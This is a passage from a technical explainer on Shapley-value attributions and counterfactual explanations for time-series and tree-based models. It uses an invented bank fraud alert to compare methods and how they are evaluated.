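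These results come from signals measured at regular intervals. In an account history, an arbitrary cut can separate two events that only matter together. To avoid splitting related evidence, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups variables that tend to move together, looks for times when each group's behaviour changes, and gives one attribution to each group in each period. In the fraud case, if the password change and the transfer form a single part, that part gets 0.75 and the login gets 0.05 under the original baseline. The 0.75 includes the 0.40 that the two events add only in combination, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how two separate attributions are connected. However, she can no longer see what either event did alone.

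She may also need to choose which score to explain. Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*, used a model that estimates, for each day of an intensive-care stay, whether a patient has an infection that resists several drugs. Their method, IT-SHAP, adapts TimeSHAP to explain each day's estimate from the record up to that day, using a mask to handle stays of different lengths. If the bank's model scored the account after every event, IT-SHAP would give separate attributions for the scores at the login and the transfer. An auditor who asks why nobody acted before the transfer needs the attributions for the login score, because those for the later score include the transfer itself.

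### Old events that cancel out

TimeSHAP's pruning step merges older events when their total attribution is small. Suppose that, a week before the password change, the customer had changed his phone number and then proved his identity at a branch. The model scores the complete history 0.85, and it also gives 0.85 when both older events are at baseline. With only the two older events real, it gives 0.05, the same as for an empty history. The attribution of the older block is then:

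$$\tfrac12\bigl\{[0.05-0.05]+[0.85-0.85]\bigr\}=0$$

TimeSHAP would merge the two events, even with a stricter tolerance. But suppose the score is 0.70 without the phone number change and 0.95 without the identity check. The model used both, so an analyst would be wrong to write that nothing before the password change affected the score. She would also overlook the branch visit, which may be the best evidence that the customer is genuine.

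Switching off each older event by itself would reveal both effects and would take one model run per event. This check fails when two events carry the same information, because the model can still get that information from one when the other is removed. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, built such a case with two nearly identical variables. Removing one variable at a time recovered only half of the pair's combined contribution, while Shapley values recovered about all of it. A bank that wants to check its pruning should therefore also switch off some of the older events in groups.

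### Repeating the calculation

Repeating the estimate with different random seeds shows how much the attribution depends on which coalitions were sampled. If the results vary between runs, sampling more coalitions or using a better sampling method will help.

TempShap, released in October 2026, adds parts in a random order and then in reverse. For the fraud case with the original baseline, the order P, L, T and its reverse give averages of 0.35, 0.025 and 0.425, close to the exact 0.342, 0.042 and 0.417. The error comes entirely from the 0.05 that the events add only when all three are present. If events affected the score only individually or in pairs, one order and its reverse would give the exact values.

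Zhao and colleagues tested this on weather, electricity and exchange-rate forecasts. For a recurrent network trained on the weather data, one order and its reverse gave a relative error of 22 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for two unrelated orders. With 32 such pairs, the error fell to 4 per cent. For a transformer trained on exchange rates, 32 pairs still left an error of 36 per cent. Enough samples for one model may be far too few for another, so the bank has to test its own model.

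Stable results can still be misleading. The two columns of attributions at the start of this section involve no sampling, so repeating the calculation would give the same numbers, yet the transfer's attribution is 0.417 in one column and 0.075 in the other.

### Planting a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real fraud alert, so researchers test explanation methods on models trained with artificial data, where they know which inputs matter. In one test, Zhao and colleagues made the outcome depend on one variable around step 9 of the history and on another around step 17. TempShap placed them at steps 9.4 and 16.4 on average. GroupSegment-SHAP placed them at steps 13.0 and 11.5, which reverses their order.

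GroupSegment-SHAP did best in Kim and Park's own tests. The cells it ranked as most important overlapped with the planted ones by 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for TimeSHAP. But the planted patterns were blocks of related variables over a period of time, which GroupSegment-SHAP is designed to find, and Kim and Park warn that this may have favoured it. The other study planted short signals in single variables, which suit a method that examines cells one by one.

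A bank should test TimeSHAP on planted patterns like those it expects to find. It could label artificial histories as fraud whenever a transfer follows a password change within six hours, train a copy of its model on them and use TimeSHAP to explain the copy's scores. Failure to pick out the two events would be a serious warning. Even if TimeSHAP did pick them out, this would be only limited evidence that it can explain the real model, which may have learned something more complicated. The copy also may not have learned the planted rule in the intended form.

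### Comparing methods

Agreement between two attribution methods doesn't test an assumption they share. Zhao and colleagues adapted TimeSHAP to their forecasting task, and its test results were almost the same as TempShap's. Both methods estimated Shapley values with the same baseline, so the agreement is evidence that the sampling was accurate, but not that the baseline was well chosen.

Disagreement is hard to interpret too. Hertel and colleagues found that the previous week's electricity use was the most important input to SHAPformer, while a standard method applied to an ordinary transformer put more weight on the hour and the day of the week. The two models were trained separately, so they may actually rely on different inputs. TempShap also measures something different from TimeSHAP, namely how much each cell reduced the error of a forecast. This calculation requires the actual outcome,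 so in the fraud case it could help to review the model's mistakes after an investigation, but the analyst couldn't use it when the alert arrived.

### Deletion tests

The most common test of faithfulness is to delete the parts of the input with the highest attributions and measure how much the model's output changes. If the explanation is good, the first deletions should have a large effect. But the deleted parts have to be replaced with something, so the problem of choosing a baseline comes up again.

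Each explanation does better when the deletion test uses the same baseline as the explanation. With average events as replacements, deleting the transfer lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.20 and deleting the password change lowers it to 0.25, so the explanation that ranks the transfer first passes. With the reference customer's events as replacements, deleting the transfer lowers the score only to 0.75, while deleting the password change lowers it to 0.15, so the explanation that ranks the password change first does better.

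The same thing happens with real data. Zhao and colleagues compared TempShap with PAX-TS, a method that measures how altering small parts of the input changes the forecast. They made 27 comparisons, using three datasets, three types of model and three training runs of each. TempShap replaces absent cells with training averages. When the deletion test also used training averages, TempShap won 24 of the 27 comparisons. When the test instead estimated each deleted value from the remaining values, TempShap won 3. The adapted TimeSHAP fell from 24 wins to 4.

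Even without the electricity dataset, TempShap beat the simple method of removing one cell at a time in only 5 of 18 comparisons. Poor estimated values might have hurt its results on the electricity dataset, where they were sometimes worse than plain averages.

Menadjiev and colleagues report a similar reversal. They measured how well each method's attributions matched the effect of removing the same parts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The "generated" column below uses GRAIL's realistic replacements, and the "crude" column uses replacements that need not look realistic:

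| Data | Method | Generated | Crude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals | GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 |
| Artificial signals | TimeSHAP | −0.303 | 0.550 |
| Heartbeats | GRAIL | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Heartbeats | TimeSHAP | 0.591 | 0.440 |

On the artificial signals, either method can score very well or very badly, depending on which values replace the deleted ones. The gap is smaller for heartbeats, but the winner still depends on the replacement. Kim and Park used the same averages as replacements in the explanation and the test, and report that GroupSegment-SHAP came first in deletion tests on all four of their datasets. When they tried zeros and random noise on one dataset, its score fell by less than 5 per cent. They report that check only for GroupSegment-SHAP, so it doesn't show whether the method would have stayed ahead of the others.

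The best setting can depend on the deletion test. Papadeas and colleagues found that, for one hand-gesture classifier, averages were a better baseline than zeros on one established test but worse on another. The tests use different replacement values, and one of them ignores parts of the input with negative attributions.

The bank should therefore repeat any deletion test with at least one baseline that the explanation method didn't use. For the invented account, the analyst could record that the password change made a large contribution under both baselines. She would need to name the baseline if she recorded that the transfer was the most important event.

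### What an attribution cannot tell about changes

Even an attribution that passes all these checks may not show the analyst how the model would respond to a change, for example whether a transfer of 1,500 euros would also have caused an alert. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that Shapley values can be no better than guesswork for answering such questions.

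Their theorem covers attribution methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its baseline score, and are linear. Linear means that if one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs. TimeSHAP's exact values have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the family of possible models is large enough to include ones that behave one way near the real input and another way further off, as neural networks can.

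Suppose someone sees only the attributions and must decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near the real input, such as "a smaller transfer would lower the score" and "a smaller transfer would make no difference". Any rule for deciding has one worst-case success rate across models where the first claim is true and another across models where the second is true. By the theorem, these two rates cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with rates of 0.5 and 0.5, as does always choosing the first claim, with rates of 1 and 0.

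In the fraud case, two models could give the same eight scores to the coalitions of real and average events but respond differently to other amounts. In one, the score falls steeply as the amount drops below 1,800 euros, and a transfer of 1,500 euros would score 0.45. In the other, every amount above 200 euros has the same effect, so that transfer would still score 0.85. TimeSHAP attributes 0.417 to the real transfer in both models because it only compares that transfer with an average event, so the analyst cannot tell from the attribution which model she has.

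This result describes the worst case. It doesn't show that trained fraud models often behave this way, and it doesn't make 0.417 wrong as a share of the 0.80. Someone who knows more about the model can also infer more. In a linear model, for example, an input's attribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so a reader who knows the model is linear can calculate the input's effect at any other value. That calculation isn't guaranteed to work for a recurrent network, even with a more realistic baseline.

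The analyst can answer her question by changing the amount to 1,500 euros and running the model once. Eighteen runs would cover every multiple of 100 euros up to the real amount. These answers hold only for the histories she tests, and the number of runs grows quickly when several features change together. Ten features with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations. Knowing how the bank built the model can reduce the number of runs needed. For example, if a larger amount can never lower the score, and the score at 1,500 euros is under 0.50, then the score is also under 0.50 for every smaller amount.

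## Reading counterfactuals off a decision tree

Running the model on altered histories gives reliable answers, but someone has to choose which histories to try. A decision tree makes that choice easier because its branches contain every threshold at which its output can change. These thresholds help an analyst who has to explain a recommendation, since an attribution explains only the score behind the recommendation.

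### Important for the score, irrelevant to the decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three features. Each equals 1 in the case at hand and 0 when absent, and the system acts if this score is at least 1:

$$\hat{Y} = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

With all three features present, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for $A_1$, 6 for $A_2$ and 10 for $A_3$. $A_3$ never affects the decision, even though its Shapley value makes it look the most important. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both absent, the score is zero whatever $A_3$ is. If either is present, the score is high enough for the system to act with or without $A_3$.

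A feature with a small attribution can also change the decision. In the fraud case, replacing the login with an average event lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.75, which still triggers an alert at the threshold of 0.50 but would not at a threshold of 0.80. The login's attribution is 0.042 at both thresholds, so an analyst who ignored the login because of its small attribution would be right to do so only at 0.50.

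One could compute Shapley values for the decision instead, counting an alert as 1 and no alert as 0. At the threshold of 0.50, the password change and the transfer then get 0.5 each and the login gets zero. But a system that raised an alert for either a password change or a transfer would produce the same values. Removing either event cancels the alert in the bank's system, while an analyst would have to remove both in the other system. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also construct a case in which a feature's value for the decision is zero, although changing that feature alone reverses the decision, because the effects of adding it in different orders cancel out.

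They therefore define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features where changing the whole set changes the decision, but changing only some of its members does not. At the threshold of 0.50 and with average events as replacements, the fraud case has two such sets: the password change alone and the transfer alone. Replacing both would also cancel the alert, but the pair doesn't meet the definition because replacing either one is enough.

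In a test on real loan data, the same paper simulated a lender that refused applicants whose estimated risk of default was above 23 per cent. For one refused applicant, only the loan amount and income could change, and each had a Shapley value of 0.5 for the decision. Changing either would have secured the loan. With the threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have had to change both, but the Shapley values stayed at 0.5.

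These counterfactuals still depend on the replacement values. When the researchers used averages, an unusually large loan was enough to explain this applicant's refusal. When they used values predicted from similar approved applicants, the loan amount looked normal and low income became the explanation.

### Comparing the leaves

Suppose a bank uses the following tree. If the password change is under 24 hours old, the tree gives an alert when the amount exceeds 500 euros or the device is new. Otherwise it gives an alert only above 5,000 euros. Each possible path ends in a leaf, which holds the output:

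| Leaf | Change under 24 hours old | Over 500 euros | New device | Over 5,000 euros | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | – | – | alert |
| B | true | false | true | – | alert |
| C | true | false | false | – | no alert |
| D | false | – | – | true | alert |
| E | false | – | – | false | no alert |

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Desiderata for Interpretability*, propose building a table from any decision tree, with each condition marked as true, false or not applicable. Their algorithm then counts the changes between every pair of leaves. To explain a case, it looks up the smallest change that leads to a different output.

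The fraud case has a password change 3 hours old, an amount of 1,800 euros and a new device, which puts it in leaf A. Leaves C and E give no alert. The case would reach leaf E if the password change were at least 24 hours old, because the amount is already below 5,000 euros. It would reach leaf C if the amount were at most 500 euros and the device were known. Leaf E requires one change to the case and leaf C requires two, so by this count the best explanation is that there would have been no alert if the password change had been at least 24 hours old.

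The number of changes needed depends on the case as well as its leaf. A transfer of 8,000 euros would also end in leaf A but would need two changes to reach E. The two-page paper does not specify how to count a condition that applies on only one of the two paths, so checking the case's actual values is safest.

Sokol and Flach warn that people tend to apply counterfactuals too widely. They suggest stating the conditions under which a counterfactual holds, as in "you would have got the loan on a higher income, provided you kept the same job". Leaf E provides such a condition in the fraud case, because an older password change prevents the alert only if the transfer is 5,000 euros or less. The explanation stays short even when the tree has hundreds of leaves, since it includes only what has to change. Sokol and Flach left user testing for later work.

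### Choosing the cheapest change

The explanation with the fewest changes may involve a very large change, or one that nobody could make. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, let the user set a cost for each change and give an algorithm that always finds the cheapest counterfactual. It finds the closest point to the case within each leaf that has the desired output, then picks the cheapest of those points. In an ordinary tree, where each split tests one feature, the closest value of a numerical feature is a median:

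$$x_d^* = \text{median}(\bar{x}_d,\ l_d,\ u_d)$$

Here $\bar{x}_d$ is the case's value for feature $d$, and $l_d$ and $u_d$ are the leaf's lower and upper limits. A value within the limits stays the same, and any other value moves to the nearer limit. For leaf E, the age of the password change becomes the median of 3, 24 and infinity, which is 24 hours, and the amount stays at 1,800 euros. For leaf C, the amount drops to 500 euros and the device changes to a known one.

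Suppose a change of 24 hours, a change of 1,000 euros and a change of device each count as one unit of distance. E is then 21/24, or 0.875, units away, and C is 1.3 + 1 = 2.3 units away. If every 6 hours counted as one unit instead, E would be 3.5 units away and C would be closer. The algorithm is exact, but its result depends on weights that someone at the bank has to choose.

The user can also forbid changes. In one example, a tree predicted that a man earned less than 50,000 dollars a year. The smallest change that reversed the prediction involved his race, his country of birth and a small investment loss. After the researchers fixed his race, country and sex, the algorithm changed his education, marital status and working hours. After they also fixed his education and marital status, it proposed a different job and small changes to his investment gains and losses. All three counterfactuals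 described the tree correctly, although the first would have been useless as advice.

The closest counterfactual always lies at the edge of a leaf. In the fraud case, a transfer from a known device triggers an alert at 501 euros but not at 500. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest shrinking each leaf slightly before the search to give the result a safety margin.

The method also covers oblique trees, in which a split tests a weighted sum of several features. For example, a split might compare the amount in hundreds of euros, minus the hours since the password change, with 10. The fraud case gives 18 − 3 = 15, which is 5 over the limit. A transfer 500 euros smaller would bring it down to 10. So would a password change made 5 hours earlier, or a transfer 300 euros smaller with a password change made 2 hours earlier. Because a larger change in one feature can now make up for a smaller change in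 another, the median formula no longer works, and the algorithm uses standard optimisation software within each leaf. In tests on six datasets, the average time per explanation was always under a second.

### When the tree only imitates the model

If the tree itself makes the recommendation, its counterfactuals are exact. But the bank in the worked case uses a recurrent network, and the tree is a surrogate trained to imitate it. A counterfactual from the surrogate is only a guess about the network, so the bank has to run the network on the altered history:

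| Altered history | Surrogate tree | Network's score | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password change 24 hours before the transfer | no alert | 0.58 | alert |
| Transfer of 500 euros from a known device | no alert | 0.31 | no alert |

The bank must reject the older password change as an explanation because the alert would still have occurred with a day-old password change. This holds even though that option alters only one feature and the original scoring favored it. The smaller transfer from a known device does cancel the alert.

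The score is 0.58, whereas replacing the password change with an average event gave only 0.25. Here the change is still in the history, followed by a login from a new device and a transfer. The tree has a sharp cutoff between 23 and 24 hours, but the network's score may fall gradually as the password change gets older.

The tree also requires both the smaller amount and the known device, but the network may not. To find out, the bank has to run the network with each change alone. If a 500-euro transfer from the new device scored below 0.50, the known device would be unnecessary and the analyst should leave it out of the explanation.

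### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. It differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with what happened. A good surrogate should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

When alerts are rare, overall fidelity can be misleading. In the earlier example of 100,000 transactions, the model flagged 970. A tree that never gave an alert would agree with the model on the other 99,030, for a fidelity of 99 per cent, but it couldn't explain any of the alerts. The bank should also measure how many of the model's alerts the surrogate reproduces, and how many of the surrogate's alerts the model also gives.

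A particular counterfactual can be unreliable even when the tree has high fidelity among alerts. Fidelity is averaged over real histories, but a counterfactual is an altered history at the edge of a leaf, where small differences between the tree and the network are most likely to matter.

### What summary features leave out

The surrogate tree has three inputs: the hours since the password change, the amount, and whether the device is new. These inputs don't preserve the order of events. A customer might log in from a new phone and then change his password, or a thief might change the password and then log in from a new device. The tree can't distinguish these two cases if the amount and the time since the password change are the same. The network might, because it reads the events in order.

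Counterfactuals from this tree can't include the order of events or anything else missing from its inputs, such as an identity check at a bank branch. The summary also fits more than one history. "A password change 24 hours old" could mean that only the password change moves 21 hours earlier, or that the login moves with it. The score of 0.58 is for the first case. Methods that search for changes in the history itself avoid this ambiguity.

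Choosing better inputs for the tree can preserve some of the order of events. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) describes an earlier method that finds events such as trends and peaks in a signal, groups similar ones and trains a decision tree on them. For the fraud model, an analyst could add an input such as "new device after password change", but would still have to guess in advance which patterns the network uses.

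### Local surrogates

A small decision tree may imitate a complicated model well near one case, even if it can't do so everywhere. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) creates many artificial cases similar to the one being explained, gets the original model's output for each, and trains a decision tree on the results. The path to the case's leaf gives a rule that accounts for the output, and nearby leaves with a different output give counterfactuals.

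For the fraud alert, LORE might vary the three summary features around 3 hours, 1,800 euros and a new device. But the network needs complete histories, so someone has to turn each set of three values back into a sequence of events. The tree will imitate the network's response to those particular sequences. Its counterfactuals need checking against the network, especially if they lie far from the artificial cases.

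Local rules can work badly when people apply them to other cases. *Beyond Heatmaps*, Mozolewski's slides from March 2026, reports results on a coal-mine task with nine classes. The original model was right 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for rules from LORE and 83.3 per cent for PHAR, a method from his own research group. LORE is meant to explain single cases, and this result is weak evidence of how well it does that. But it does show why an analyst shouldn't use the rule from one alert as a general description of the model.

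The slides also describe a way to combine local rules into one surrogate for the whole model, with a fixed procedure for resolving conflicts between rules. On the coal-mine task, the surrogate was right 88.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as the original model. Similar accuracy doesn't establish high fidelity, however, because the two models would disagree on 23.6 per cent of cases if their mistakes never overlapped.

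### Forests of trees

Many models for tabular data are ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. A bank whose fraud model is an ensemble doesn't need a surrogate to find counterfactuals, but the search is much harder than for one tree. Every case ends in one leaf of each tree, so ten trees with five leaves each have up to 9.8 million combinations of leaves. Changing one tree's output may also leave the decision the same. If three trees all vote for an alert, changing one vote still leaves a majority of two to one.

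An earlier method, Feature Tweaking, proposes changes based on one tree at a time and so runs into this problem. FOCUS, a method from Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, searches with the whole ensemble. An ordinary split gives no hint of which way to move, because its output stays constant until the value crosses the threshold. FOCUS replaces each split with a smooth curve. For the test of whether a password change is at least 24 hours old, the curve is:

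$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(h-24)}}$$

Here $h$ is the actual age in hours and $\sigma$ sets how steep the curve is. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a password change counts as 11 per cent "old" after 3 hours, 20 per cent after 10 hours and 50 per cent after 24 hours. The search can now detect that an older password change moves the output in the right direction. A larger $\sigma$ approximates the tree's split more closely, but makes the curve almost flat away from the threshold.

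The search balances changing the output against staying close to the original case. It uses the smooth copy to choose a direction and the original ensemble to check whether the output has changed, so a case that changes only the copy's output is not accepted as a counterfactual.

Lucic and colleagues compared FOCUS with Feature Tweaking in 36 settings, combining four datasets, three types of tree model and three distance measures. On average, FOCUS found closer counterfactuals in 20 settings and Feature Tweaking in 8, with no significant difference in the other 8. FOCUS usually did better on ensembles and worse on single trees, for which an exact method is available. FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every case. The choice of distance measure sometimes reversed the advice. For one loan applicant, the counterfactual found with one measure increased the share of accounts with a balance,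 while an equally valid one found with another measure decreased it.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, report that FOCUS was slow on large forests and often failed to find a counterfactual. This may be compatible with the results of Lucic and colleagues, whose FOCUS experiments used at most 23 features and settings selected to produce a counterfactual for every case. A bank whose model uses hundreds of features can't assume the same success rate.

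The 2023 paper proposes a simpler search, LIRE, which considers only combinations of leaves that contain at least one real data point. A forest built from 50,000 cases therefore has at most 50,000 combinations to check. For forests of ordinary trees, the search took less than a second even in the largest experiments. The result may be further from the original case than the best possible counterfactual, but it is more likely to be realistic because at least one real case falls within the same region. For a fraud analyst who wants to know how the alert differs from normal activity, realism probably matters more than finding the closest counterfactual.

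### Using counterfactuals as the baseline

Counterfactuals can also supply the baseline for Shapley values. In the previous section, changing the baseline from average events to one legitimate customer raised the password change's attribution from 0.342 to 0.625. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) introduced CF-SHAP, which uses a group of similar cases that received the other output as the baseline. In the paper's experiments, the group was the 100 nearest such cases in the training data.

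The method averages the model's score over the group whenever a feature is absent. This gives the same result as calculating the attributions against each comparison case separately and averaging them. Suppose the bank compares the alert with two customers:

| Event | Customer who sent 1,500 euros | Customer who sent 600 euros | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password change | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
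| Login | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Transfer | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.175 |

CF-SHAP also reports whether each feature is above or below the group's average. The two customers sent 1,050 euros on average, so it would mark the amount's direction as down. The analyst would learn that the password change was the main difference from similar accounts without an alert, and that those accounts sent less on average.

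Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP on two loan datasets and one wine dataset. Simulated users changed the features with the highest attributions in the suggested direction until the model's output changed. CF-SHAP led to the smaller change more often than three standard baselines did. But the simulated users followed fixed rules, so the test doesn't show how real people would act. The standard methods also had to use one general direction per feature, while CF-SHAP used directions specific to each case, so some of its advantage may have come from those directions rather than the new baseline.

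The result is still an attribution, so it doesn't show which changes would cancel the alert. The experiments also used fixed lists of features. For account histories, the bank would have to decide which histories count as similar and how to match events when one history is longer than another.

### Interval rules for time series

PHAR converts attributions for a signal into rules about the signal's values at particular times. It selects the time steps with the largest attributions, varies their values together and finds a range for each step within which the model's output stays the same. Each rule lists these ranges and the output that goes with them. A rule's coverage is the share of test cases that fit all its ranges, and its confidence is how many of those cases get the stated output from the model.

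Mozolewski and colleagues illustrate this with a recording of one heartbeat. A rule from an existing method, Anchor, had two conditions, a confidence of 90 per cent and a coverage of 20 per cent. The rule that PHAR made from SHAP attributions had 14 conditions, a confidence of 100 per cent and a coverage of 2 per cent. The perfect confidence is less impressive than it looks because the rule covers so few cases. The researchers set aside a quarter of the dataset's 200 heartbeats for testing, so 2 per cent would be a single heartbeat, presumably the one the rule was made to explain.

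In the slides, Mozolewski reports results over 43 datasets. The median confidence was 94 per cent for rules from SHAP and 87 per cent for rules from Anchor. PHAR can also combine rules from several methods. When it kept every condition, the combined rules had a median of 42.6 conditions, too many for most people to follow. Discarding the less useful conditions reduced the median to 6, with a confidence of 94 per cent and a coverage of 12 per cent.

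To help experts check a rule, PHAR overlays a real signal from the opposite class on the signal being explained. A cardiologist can then see where the other heartbeat leaves the ranges the rule requires. The slides call these examples "verifiable counterfactuals", and they are realistic because they come from actual recordings. But the other heartbeat may differ in many places the rule doesn't mention, and any of those differences could have caused the different output. Mozolewski and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as diagnostic rather than causal.

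Breaking a rule also doesn't guarantee a different output. One correct rule in the fraud tree is that a transfer of over 500 euros less than 24 hours after a password change leads to an alert. A transfer of 400 euros breaks this rule, but if the device is new, the tree still gives an alert through leaf B. To show that a stretch of a heartbeat made the difference, a researcher would have to change only that stretch and run the model again.

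## Finding a changed history that would change the recommendation

A counterfactual from a surrogate tree can change only the tree's own summary features. Finding out how the history itself would have had to differ requires searching among complete histories and running the model on each candidate. Most methods for this come from research on time series, which are signals measured at regular intervals, such as heart traces. The experiments below all use such signals, so some of the ideas need adapting for a bank's log of events.

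### The search problem

In the basic version, which Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, take over from work on tables of data, the search looks for the closest series that gets a different output. Many methods add further terms. For the fraud alert, a fuller version would be:

$$\min_{X'}\; d(X,X')+\lambda_1 N(X,X')+\lambda_2 G(X,X')+\lambda_3 U(X')\quad\text{subject to } f(X')<0.50$$

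$X$ is the real history, $X'$ is the changed one, and $f$ is the model's score. $d$ is the distance between $X$ and $X'$, $N$ is the number of changed cells, and $G$ is the number of separate stretches that contain them. $U$ measures how unlike real histories $X'$ is. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term matters.

Without the condition on the score, the search would return the original history, because its distance from itself is zero. Some methods replace the condition with a penalty for missing the desired output, but they can also return the original history if the penalty is too small. Without the distance, the search could return any account that raised no alert.

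Minimising distance alone can still produce poor counterfactuals. In a heart trace of 1,000 readings, raising every reading by 0.1 gives a Euclidean distance of √(1,000 × 0.01) = √10 ≈ 3.16, the same as raising only ten readings by 1. A cardiologist can examine ten changed readings much more easily than 1,000, and the sparsity term $N$ favours the ten. Distance and sparsity don't distinguish ten scattered readings from ten consecutive ones. The contiguity term $G$ favours consecutive readings, which the cardiologist can see as one feature. If all ten rise by exactly 1, the trace has a sudden step that no heart produces, and the model's output for it may be arbitrary. The plausibility term $U$ penalises such unrealistic traces.

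Plausibility is the hardest of these to measure. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026), a survey of the field, finds no generally accepted measure of it. The survey mentions simple limits, such as forbidding negative values where none can occur, and checks that a changed series keeps the rhythm and frequencies of real ones.

The choice of distance matters too. A heartbeat that keeps its shape but comes a twentieth of a second late differs from the original at almost every reading. Dynamic time warping avoids this by stretching or compressing the time axis to line up two series before comparing them. It would be a bad choice for the bank, because a transfer three hours after a password change is more suspicious than one three weeks after. Contiguity also needs care there, because the login separates the password change from the transfer. Changing both therefore counts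 as two stretches, even though the model responds to them together.

### Ways of searching

Native Guide, a method from 2021, finds the nearest real case with the other output and copies part of it into the original, using importance scores to choose the part. For the fraud alert, the nearest such case might be the reference customer used earlier as a baseline. Replacing the password change with his first login lowers the score to 0.15 and cancels the alert. The edited history may combine real events in a way that doesn't occur in practice. The method also needs a suitable neighbour and tends to favour common patterns.

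Other methods look for shapelets, short stretches whose shape is typical of one class. In a heart trace, a shapelet might be the raised segment after the main spike that often accompanies an infarction. These methods find the stretch that resembles the shapelet and reshape it, or replace it with a shape typical of the desired class. The resulting explanations are compact and use patterns that experts may recognise. These methods can fail when the model responds to a slow trend across the whole series, since no short stretch contains the trend.

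Evolutionary methods such as TSEvo start with many altered copies of the series. They change the copies at random, combine them, keep the best and repeat. They need only the model's scores. Multi-SpaCE limits the changes to a few unbroken stretches, which may lie in several variables at once. The result is usually a set of candidates, none of which is better than another on every goal. For the fraud alert, the set might include these:

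| Changed history | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of 500 euros | One cell | 0.44 |
| Transfer of 500 euros, known device at login and transfer | Three cells | 0.31 |
| Ordinary login in place of the password change | One whole event | 0.15 |

The first row shows that the smaller transfer cancels the alert without a known device, which the surrogate tree left unclear. This row is also the closest to the threshold, so an analyst who wants a safety margin may prefer a larger change.

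Glacier can search in a latent space, a compressed form of the data. An encoder network learns to turn each series into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network learns to rebuild the series from that list. The search adjusts the numbers until the model gives the desired output for the rebuilt series. The results tend to look realistic because the decoder has learned from real series. However, the numbers have no obvious meaning, and the decoder may alter parts of the series that had nothing to do with the output. Glacier can also search the original series directly, and with either method it can confine the changes to chosen stretches.

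### What each method gives up

Schlegel and Seidl sort the methods into six families and rate them. The ratings are judgements based on published results and on how the methods work:

| Family | Coherence over time | Sparsity | Realism | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation | Low to medium | Low | Low to medium | Low |
| Evolutionary | High | High | Medium to high | High |
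| Borrowing from real cases | High | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Latent space | High | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Segments, including shapelets | Very high | High | High | Medium |
| Hybrids | High | High | High | Medium to high |

Direct optimisation adjusts the readings themselves, usually by following the model's gradients. In Schlegel and Seidl's own experiments, it could change over 70 per cent of a series by tiny amounts, while evolutionary methods changed as little as 10 per cent. Evolutionary methods are slower, with reported runs of minutes to hours per case, which is acceptable for an auditor but too long for an analyst with a customer on the telephone.

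The survey also points out that few methods preserve long-range patterns such as seasons and trends. A changed account history could therefore look normal from one event to the next but lack the customer's monthly rent payment.

### Heart recordings

*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) draws on real cases to explain a network that classifies clinical heart recordings. Each ten-second recording has twelve leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles. The network assigns each recording one or more of five labels: normal, infarction, ST/T change, conduction disturbance and hypertrophy.

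The researchers first used SHAP attributions to find influential readings and converted them into interval rules with PHAR, the method described in the previous section. They grouped similar recordings within each class and stored the most central recording from each group, 27 in all. Measuring the similarities took about 89 hours, but they had to do it only once.

To explain a new recording, the method picks the closest stored recording with the desired label and lines up its heartbeats with the patient's. Then it copies over the readings that differ most, starting with about 10 per cent and adding more until the network gives the desired output. It drops isolated changes shorter than ten readings. All this takes under a second. The study compared three versions on 963 recordings:

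| Version | Desired output reached | Share of signal changed |
|---|---|---|
| Entire stored recording | 100% | 98% |
| Largest differences only | 100% | 80% |
| Largest differences, heartbeats lined up | 81.3% | 78% |

A change to 78 per cent of a recording is hardly sparse. Lining up the heartbeats lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points and the share of the recording changed by less than 2 points, although it did make the changes smaller. Success in the last version also varied widely with the desired label, from 98.9 per cent for infarction to 13.2 per cent for hypertrophy. Only 23 hypertrophy recordings were clear enough to be candidates for storage. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because the normal class had 377 candidates and reached only 68.1 per cent.

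Mozolewski and colleagues also report a 43 per cent improvement in "temporal stability" and take it to mean that the counterfactuals remain valid after small shifts in time. Their formula doesn't support this, because it compares each changed recording with a shifted copy of itself without using the network's output for the copy.

Three clinicians reviewed the results in interviews. They preferred seeing one counterfactual with the important regions highlighted to seeing several at once. They were concerned when a change from normal to infarction appeared in chest leads that didn't match the known location of such an infarct. Copying readings from a real patient therefore did not guarantee a result that made medical sense.

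### Rehabilitation exercises

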